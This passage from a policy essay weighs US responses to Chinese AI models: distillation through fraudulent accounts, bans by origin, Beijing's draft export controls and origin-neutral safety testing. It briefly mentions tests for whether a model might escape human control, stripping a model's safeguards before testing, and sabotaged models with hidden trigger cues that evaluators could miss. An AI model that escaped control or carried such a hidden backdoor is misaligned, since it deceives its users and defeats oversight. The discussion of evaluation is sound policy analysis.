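Distillation also changes what a lab gains from spending on safety. The lab in the earlier example would lose $3 billion if copying shortened its lead from eight months to five. Better API security would recover $1 billion for each month of lead it restored, but safety research that customers do not notice would bring in nothing directly, so the lab might cut that research to save money.

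Copying could therefore shift spending from one kind of protection to another, though some work serves both purposes. A system that spots thousands of linked accounts sending systematic questions will catch distillers, and a similar system can catch a criminal group using the model to find software flaws. Nobody outside the labs has published spending figures that would show whether distillation has reduced safety budgets.

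According to Stout, Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could send in a few weeks. Few accounts would have stood out on their own, so Anthropic had to look for connections between them to catch the fraud.

Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, argues that a ban on distillation would be unenforceable because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. Fedasiuk wants the government to punish the fraud instead, such as false accounts and hidden proxies, but thinks even complete success would only slow Chinese developers, since they also do serious research of their own. R1's efficiency gains, for example, came mainly from a change in reinforcement learning.

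In October 2026 Anthropic made its models' reasoning harder to extract, as Zhou described. Reasoning is especially valuable to a distiller because it shows how a model reached its answer. Honest customers also use it to find out, for example, why an agent deleted the wrong file, and outside researchers examine it for signs that a model is misleading its users. Hiding more of the reasoning makes copying harder, but it also hinders these customers and researchers. OpenAI had moved the other way in February 2025, when it showed o3-mini users more of the model's reasoning shortly after R1's had been made fully visible. Stricter identity checks also burden customers, mainly small ones and those in countries where documents are difficult to verify.

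Stout argues that restricting open models would reward the labs for weak API security. Distillation hurts a lab because the copy competes with the original. If the government keeps the copy out of the American market, the lab loses less and has less reason to prevent further copying. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Stout adds that the API's owner can stop distillation at the lowest cost because it sees sign-ups, payments and patterns of queries long before any regulator can.

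The argument is sound, but an American ban would shield the labs from only part of the loss. They would still compete with the copy in Europe, India and everywhere else, and would still have to worry about American rivals distilling their models. The moral hazard would be greater for a lab that sold mostly to American government agencies and regulated firms, because a procurement ban would reserve those customers for it.

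Stout's case is weaker on fraud that one lab cannot detect alone. A proxy service that spreads its requests across several labs may look harmless to each. Sharing information between labs would help, and so could criminal investigations or sanctions on the proxy operators. None of these measures would keep a foreign model out of the American market, so they would not shield the labs from competition.

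### Protection in return for safety duties

A government could protect domestic labs from foreign competition on the condition that they meet enforceable safety standards. Such bargains have worked best when officials could withdraw the benefit from individual companies.

In Chile, for example, the government grants vehicle inspection concessions by public tender and can revoke them. A local monopolist that passes polluting cars therefore risks its whole business for little gain, since it has no rival to lose customers to. Barahona and colleagues recommend a single firm in each area, which they estimate would raise the benefits of the programme in Santiago from 3.6 to 5.9 times its costs. Firms would still compete for the concession at each tender. However, the threat of losing the concession does not work well by itself, because firms that faced the same threat cheated once they had a rival.

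American drug law offers another case. Since 1997, a company can receive six more months of protection from generic competitors, but only after it completes trials in children that the Food and Drug Administration has requested. Companies have carried out many such trials, but the arrangement has often been expensive. In a study of nine drugs published in JAMA in 2007, Jennifer Li and colleagues estimated that the companies' net returns ranged from a loss of $8.9 million to a gain of $507.9 million. Six months of protection is worth far more for a best-selling drug than for a minor one, though the trials may cost about the same.

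Import protection is harder to use in this way because it covers a whole industry. In 1984 Congress allowed limits on steel imports to continue only if the major steel companies reinvested nearly all their cash flow from steel and spent some of it on retraining workers. These conditions applied to the major companies as a group, so one that neglected its duties could benefit from the others' spending. A ban on Chinese models would have the same flaw. If OpenAI met its safety duties and xAI did not, the government could not expose only xAI to competition from Kimi K3, because lifting the ban would punish both.

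Officials would also be reluctant to lift the ban. They would have justified it on security grounds, and letting Chinese models back in because an American lab had skipped a test would make little sense as a security measure. The labs would know this, so the threat of lifting the ban would have little effect on them.

The government has more credible ways to reward or punish a single lab, and they don't depend on keeping foreign competitors out. It could buy only from labs that pass independent tests, or fine labs that break binding rules. An article in Just Security proposes testing every sufficiently capable model, foreign or American, before it enters the market.

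In the White House Accord of September 2026, six companies, the five developers and the chip maker Nvidia, took on safety obligations without getting trade protection in return. They agreed to set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The agreement is voluntary, has no penalties, and does not limit how fast labs develop their models. Gan estimates that if every lab raised the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25% without such a limit, the race would still speed up, but the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. With a common limit on speed as well, the estimated risk would fall to 4%.

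A common limit on the pace of AI development would be the hardest duty to enforce and the most exposed to foreign competition. Fudenberg and Koh recount that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. American law could hold American labs to one pace but not Moonshot or DeepSeek, and barring Americans from using those companies' models would not slow the companies to the same pace.

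## Would restrictions stop capable models from spreading?

American law reaches some users of Chinese models much better than others. A company in Ohio with a legal department would probably stop using a banned model. A criminal would keep a copy or rent access abroad, and a ministry in Cairo would have no duty to comply. A ban would therefore reduce use most among the people least likely to misuse the model. It could still slow the spread of dangerous skills if it delayed the next model. Whether it caused a delay would depend on Chinese developers' chips and money, and on Beijing, which can stop a release before anyone can download it.

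### Firms and researchers that would comply

Restrictions can reach large American hosts most easily, and Kimi K3's licence makes this easier still. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, the licence requires a separate agreement with Moonshot from any company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over 12 months. IEEPA sanctions on Moonshot would forbid that agreement. Every large American host would then have to drop K3 or breach its licence, even if the model file stayed legal. A smaller host needs no agreement and might continue to offer K3.

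Universities would also comply, and they use these models heavily. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined research papers that relied on a single family of models. In 2026, 44% of those papers used an open-weight family, and Chinese models made up 60.5% of that use, so roughly a quarter of the papers used a Chinese model. Among papers that compared several families, 62.1% included Qwen. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) report in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that American researchers use Chinese open models about as often as Chinese researchers do. A ban on use would deprive American laboratories, including those that study how safeguards fail, of a standard research tool that their foreign colleagues could still use.

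### Who records where a model came from?

A ban that covers derivative models works only if someone knows which model each one was built from. The best count is in *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracks about 1,500 leading open models on Hugging Face. Chinese models' share of new derivatives rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. Qwen alone accounted for 69%, and all other Chinese developers for about 1%, so blacklisting Moonshot or DeepSeek would barely affect the creation of new derivatives.

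Lambert and Brand identify derivatives by a tag in which the uploader names the parent model. They count only derivatives that have a parent on their list and more than five downloads, and they exclude copies merely repackaged to run on a personal computer. These rules are sensible for measuring influence, but they miss the models an enforcement officer would most want to find. A retrained version of Qwen is not counted if its uploader leaves the tag blank. A model built on another person's derivative of Qwen is probably not counted either if its uploader names only that derivative. Nobody seems to have measured what share of derivatives have a recorded parent.

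Records of which models companies use may get worse as the models move into products. Jin and colleagues found that researchers at American companies refer to Chinese models in their papers, but American patents hardly mention them, while often mentioning Llama, ChatGPT and Claude. They take this as a sign that companies hide Chinese models once lawyers are involved. Publication delays could explain some of this, because patent applications normally become public 18 months after filing, so most of those published by mid-2026 date from before DeepSeek's R1. Repeating the search in 2027 would be a better test.

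Derivatives can also outperform the models they are built from. Jin and colleagues compared official releases with their derivatives on standard benchmarks and found that, in every size class, the best derivatives repeatedly matched or beat the original. The advantage was largest among small models. Some of it may not be real, because the top score among thousands of entries on a public benchmark is partly due to luck, and some uploaders train on the test questions. Still, a government that tested only the official release could underestimate the capabilities of the models people are using.

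### Attackers need only one copy

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers only. Within about a week, someone had posted them publicly on BitTorrent, where users share pieces of a file directly with one another. Meta sent takedown notices, but copies kept circulating and people soon built on them. Recalling a released model is unlikely to succeed because a single remaining copy is enough to put the file back online. If 10,000 people hold a banned model and 99.9% of them delete it, ten copies remain.

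Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* objects that governments ban guns and child sexual abuse images even though some criminals still get them. It argues that people who want a dangerous model's weights usually need a platform such as Hugging Face, or servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that an American ban can reach all of these.

The objection is strongest for very large models. At one byte per parameter, K3's weights alone would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips. Few criminals own that much hardware, so most would have to rent it or pay a host. If American hosts stopped offering K3, a casual wrongdoer might give up or settle for a weaker model.

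A more determined user could go to a host in another country or to Moonshot's own API. Small models hardly need a host, because those with fewer than 10 billion parameters run on a good laptop. They account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track, though they are also the least dangerous models. The comparison with guns and images is also limited because those laws punish mere possession, while the proposals against Chinese models mostly restrict hosting, selling and government purchasing. The exemption for informational materials would make a possession offence hard to create under existing powers.

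### Delaying the next model

Restrictions that affect Chinese developers before they release a model, such as chip controls, could do more. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Chinese AI founders think their country is about two years behind in computing power. Their models are only months behind, so the shortfall has not delayed them proportionally. If tighter chip controls stretched that lag from six months to nine, each dangerous capability would reach the public three months later, and software makers would have that much longer to fix their flaws. The delay would be useful, particularly after a sudden jump in hacking ability, but it would not stop the capability from spreading.

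Cutting the developers' income would be less effective. According to Sharma, Moonshot's API revenue has reportedly tripled since it released K3, but the share from Americans is not public. Alibaba gives Qwen away to bring customers to its cloud business, whose AI revenue helps justify about $17 billion a year in infrastructure spending. Losing American API fees would barely affect Alibaba, whose models are the base for most new derivatives. Moonshot and other smaller developers are more exposed, although investors can cover a shortfall for some time.

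Less publication would not mean less development either. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, says in *Our position on open-weights models* that his main fear is that authoritarian governments will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. He argues that this danger does not depend on whether they publish the weights or whether American businesses use their models.

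### What Beijing has proposed

Only the Chinese government can forbid a Chinese company to publish a model. In July 2026 it discussed foreign access to their models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, including options as far as barring public release, according to the think tank CNAS (2026), which cites Reuters. By August, Cheung and Wang saw Beijing moving towards a tiered system in which developers would release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review, and keep the most sensitive ones for domestic use.

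The formal proposal came on 16 October. It would add 23 AI technologies, among them techniques for large models, agents and computing clusters, to China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. A Xinhua report by 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, sets out how the ministry would treat the ways a restricted model can reach foreigners:

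| Route abroad | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| The developer publishes the technology as open source | Automatic licence, with approval almost as soon as the developer files |
| Foreign customers use the developer's API, website or app | No export licence |
| The developer installs the model locally for foreign use | Licence required |
| The developer runs the model in its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence or similar relief |
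| The technology is already public | Outside the controls |

The draft is much milder than the options reported in July. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) suggests that its distinctions could let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while the government gains more oversight. The draft also leaves API access unrestricted, which is the form of use that worries American officials most because customers of a Chinese API send their data to China.

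Much depends on how officials classify each model. The draft restricts AI-assisted discovery of software flaws but prohibits AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code, and the automatic licence would not cover prohibited technologies. A model that is good at finding flaws can often write code to exploit them, so it could arguably fall into either category. Zhipu's next release may be the first that is hard to classify.

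Companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance. Under MOFCOM's announcement *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), licensing Chinese technology for use abroad counts as an export, and an open licence fits that description fairly well. But exporters must state the recipient, country, use and expected value on the registration form, and a developer that posts its weights for the whole world cannot name a recipient and often has no price. Officials will have to exempt public releases from registration or create another procedure for them.

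CNAS's October commentary on the draft, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, describes a potential shift in Beijing's long embrace of open-weight models. As written, the proposal would add a check on releases but still allow most of them. Webster points out that the government could have stopped DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and K3 but did not, so officials evidently found the risk acceptable. Zhipu has since published GLM-5.3. The commerce ministry also plans to remove outdated technologies from the export catalogue, according to *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). If the ministry later applied the catalogue more strictly, foreigners might get each generation of Chinese models only after a better one had replaced it in China.

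### Do American measures push Beijing to close the door?

American measures seem both to limit and to encourage the spread of capable models. Chip controls leave Chinese developers unable to serve users worldwide from their own computers, which makes open release more attractive. Cheung and Wang describe Beijing's support for open weights as a deliberate response to the chip shortage. That support also gives Chinese chip makers a common model to design for, and takes advantage of the lack of any American legal tool for regulating published weights.

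Jin and colleagues tried to measure the reaction to major American policy announcements by counting forks, the copies programmers make of a public software project to change it. Around the announcements, forks of Chinese language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week, against 0.012 for American projects, and the gap was widest around chip controls. The difference is large, but 0.143 is only one extra fork per project every seven weeks. New models were also appearing constantly at the time, which may explain some of the increase, and copying code is not the same as publishing weights. The finding fits the idea that containment encourages openness, but it does not show that containment changed any developer's decision to release a model.

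Other American measures give Beijing reasons to close Chinese models. If Washington bars American companies from using these models, Chinese developers gain less by publishing them. Zhipu's product director, Zixuan Li, said in November 2025 that the company had to be open for people to use its models, according to Uren, and that is a weaker reason to publish where people are barred from using them. American behaviour also provides a precedent. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) describes the controls discussed in July as mirroring the American order on Anthropic's models the month before. In explaining its October draft, the ministry said that all the main economies had export controls and that China was following common international practice. It denied aiming the revision at any country.

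Concern about the models' capabilities is probably the stronger motive. The draft singles out hacking tools, and Uren doubts that the Chinese government will stay comfortable for long with powerful models whose safeguards anyone can remove. That concern would grow with each release whatever Washington did. American trade measures could still affect the timing, because an American ban would make a closure easier for officials in Beijing to defend at home.

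A Chinese halt to open-weight releases would slow the spread of new models more than anything Washington has proposed. It would also deprive American start-ups of the cheap models they use, so it is odd that Congress treats it mainly as a threat. Anyone concerned mainly with misuse should welcome a well-designed security review in Beijing, even though a rival government would conduct it for its own purposes.

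### What the June order taught foreign customers

The June 2026 licence order that led Anthropic to disable Mythos 5 and Fable 5 worldwide was no longer in force by 9 July. The interruption was short, but it showed foreign businesses that a letter from one American agency could cut off their access to a product they had paid for.

Rivals immediately took advantage. Sakana, Japan's leading AI lab, advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", according to Lawfare. Lawfare expects the loss of trust to be difficult to repair. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged customers around the world to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate". Former US official Saif Khan predicted at a panel that much of the world would now prefer Chinese open-weight models to American frontier models, at least at the margin,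 according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026).

These are advertisements and predictions. No figures show how many foreign customers left Anthropic, but customers could have reason to adopt an open-weight model without leaving. Suppose a bank in Frankfurt would lose $100,000 for each day without its model and estimates a 10% chance each year of another four-week shutdown. Its expected loss is $280,000 a year, so a fallback is worth buying if it costs less than that. The bank can keep using Claude every day with a downloaded model in reserve. The reserve model could come from Mistral, Meta or Reflection as easily as from Alibaba.

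The June order strengthened the case for open weights of any origin, and Chinese developers benefited because their open models were the strongest available. Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, argues that blocking legitimate foreign customers drives them to competitors, who then keep their business. He thinks Beijing would lose customers in the same way if it locked down its own models. Users who have already downloaded a model can keep running it if either government restricts access, but it will eventually become outdated.

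### Chinese packages abroad

Most foreign governments cannot do much with model weights unless they also have chips, a data centre and trained staff. Chinese companies sell these together, as Huawei did with telecoms networks. Huawei has opened a cloud region in Egypt and launched an Arabic language model with it. It has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan. Zhipu offers what it calls sovereign AI agents to governments in China's Belt and Road programme.

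Sharma, who collected these examples, thinks the dependence they create is still shallow. Moving a Chinese model onto American chips takes days, and a ministry can switch to an American model the next quarter. Developers in Southeast Asia have deliberately built their main regional models on both American and Chinese base models. But Chinese models and chips are becoming more closely tied. In August 2025 DeepSeek adopted a number format that it said was designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. When its latest model came out in spring 2026, chips from eight Chinese makers could run it on the first day.

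The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns that uncritically adopting Chinese open-weight models would only replace one dependency with another.

An American ban would not reach these customers directly, but Washington has other ways to influence them. In 2025 Malaysia announced a sovereign AI system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, and withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. A rule on finished products could also affect foreign companies that sell to the United States. If Washington barred software containing Chinese models, a German exporter might drop those models everywhere to avoid making two versions. A buyer in Egypt with no American customers would have no such reason to drop them, and American developers would still have to offer it something better. Sharma argues that they now mostly offer closed models, which create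 the kind of dependence these governments want to escape.

### A ban by origin or a test for every model

Instead of a ban on Chinese models, Just Security proposed a safety test for every sufficiently capable model. Evaluators would examine each model for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and for signs that it might escape human control. If a model passed, hosts and software companies could sell it in the United States, but they would have to withdraw it if later testing exposed a flaw. The tester could be an industry body under government supervision, like the one that polices American stockbrokers, or auditors approved by CAISI.

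| Case | Ban by origin | Test for every capable model |
|---|---|---|
| K3 on an American host | Hosts may not offer it | Hosts may offer it if it passes |
| An American open-weight model as capable as K3 | No restriction | Same test and same threshold |
| An American product built on Qwen | Illegal, if someone can show its origin | Origin makes no difference |
| A closed American model | No restriction | Same threshold, with its filters in place |
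| A copy on an attacker's computer | No effect | No effect |

The test avoids the worst problem of a ban because nobody has to prove what a model was built from. Once the weights are public, it also needs no help from the developer, since any host could submit the file. The American and British institutes tested K3 before its weights were public, and *Test, Standardize, Restrict* estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a robust American testing programme. That would not cover testing every derivative, since it comes to at most $600 for each of the 100,000 or more models built on Qwen. Evaluators would have to try hard to make the base model dangerous, test it, and apply the result to its ordinary derivatives.

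If evaluators strip the safeguards from an open model before testing it, as an attacker would, a capable open model may fail while an equally capable closed model passes because its filters stay in place. The rule would be neutral between China and the United States but would favour closed labs over open ones. This reflects a real difference in risk, but it also gives closed labs a commercial reason to want a low threshold. Judging an open model by what it adds to those already public, as a subsidy scheme could, would limit the effect.

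Unlike testing, a ban by origin can block a deliberately sabotaged model even if evaluators never find the rare cue that triggers the sabotage. The supplier's country is therefore useful information in itself where a failure could black out a region or expose a weapons system. The risk of a hidden cue is a much weaker reason to prefer a ban when a company uses a model to sort customer emails. In January 2025, the Commerce Department barred certain software and hardware for internet-connected cars from suppliers under Chinese or Russian control. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* would combine testing with restrictions by publishing test results first, then using them to decide which Chinese models to restrict and for which uses.

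### What China requires, and what trade law allows

China already makes market access depend on a test. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to satisfy the Cyberspace Administration, whether the developer is foreign or domestic. Under a 2024 technical standard for the assessment, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, including political ones, and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones. Beijing could therefore hardly object in principle to an American test. But China's test also shows that an equal rule can shut foreigners out through its content, because an American developer could pass only by adopting the Communist Party's limits on speech.

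Trade law covers this kind of hidden discrimination. World Trade Organization rules let governments set safety standards for products, but they must treat imports no less favourably than similar domestic goods. In 2009 the United States banned cigarettes with flavours such as clove but allowed menthol. Most clove cigarettes came from Indonesia, and most menthol ones were American. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the United States in 2012, even though the law named no country.

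Trade in services has its own agreement, under which members owe equal treatment only in the sectors they have opened. In 2005, in a case brought by Antigua, the Appellate Body accepted that an American ban on online gambling could be necessary to protect public morals. But it found that the United States had not shown that it applied the ban equally, because an American law appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races.

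A safety test for AI models would therefore be easiest to defend if it measured dangers that do not depend on nationality. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes testing for ideological alignment with a foreign adversary, among other criteria, and predicts that no current Chinese model would come close to passing. A government may have good reasons to keep propaganda out of its own systems, but making that criterion a condition for selling any model to anyone would resemble the exception for menthol in the US ban on flavored cigarettes, and would invite the reply that Beijing does the same.

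In practice, China could gain little by bringing a WTO case. WTO members have not settled whether weights are goods or services, and a government can invoke an exception for essential security. The United States has blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, so a losing party can appeal and leave the case unresolved. The stronger reason for treating foreign and American models alike is political, because an origin-neutral test is easier for allies to adopt and harder for Beijing to dismiss as protection for American labs.

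### Neither can recall a published file

Neither approach can affect the copies of K3 that people already have, so a test must come before publication to prevent harm. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that developers earn each degree of openness through a rigorous risk assessment, with full release only for models shown to be safe enough. American law could require this of Meta or Reflection but not of Moonshot. A strict American rule might then hold back a risky American model while an equally capable Chinese one was released, leaving the public in the same danger and American companies with fewer domestic models to choose from.

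Only a check in both the United States and China would cover the main publishers of strong open-weight models. Just Security suggests a neutral international agency whose assessments all governments would accept, and Washington and Beijing could discuss this in the dialogue on advanced AI they set up in September. China's October draft would require developers to apply before publishing restricted technology. For now, officials would approve almost every application automatically, but an application could trigger a test for the few models that add something dangerous.
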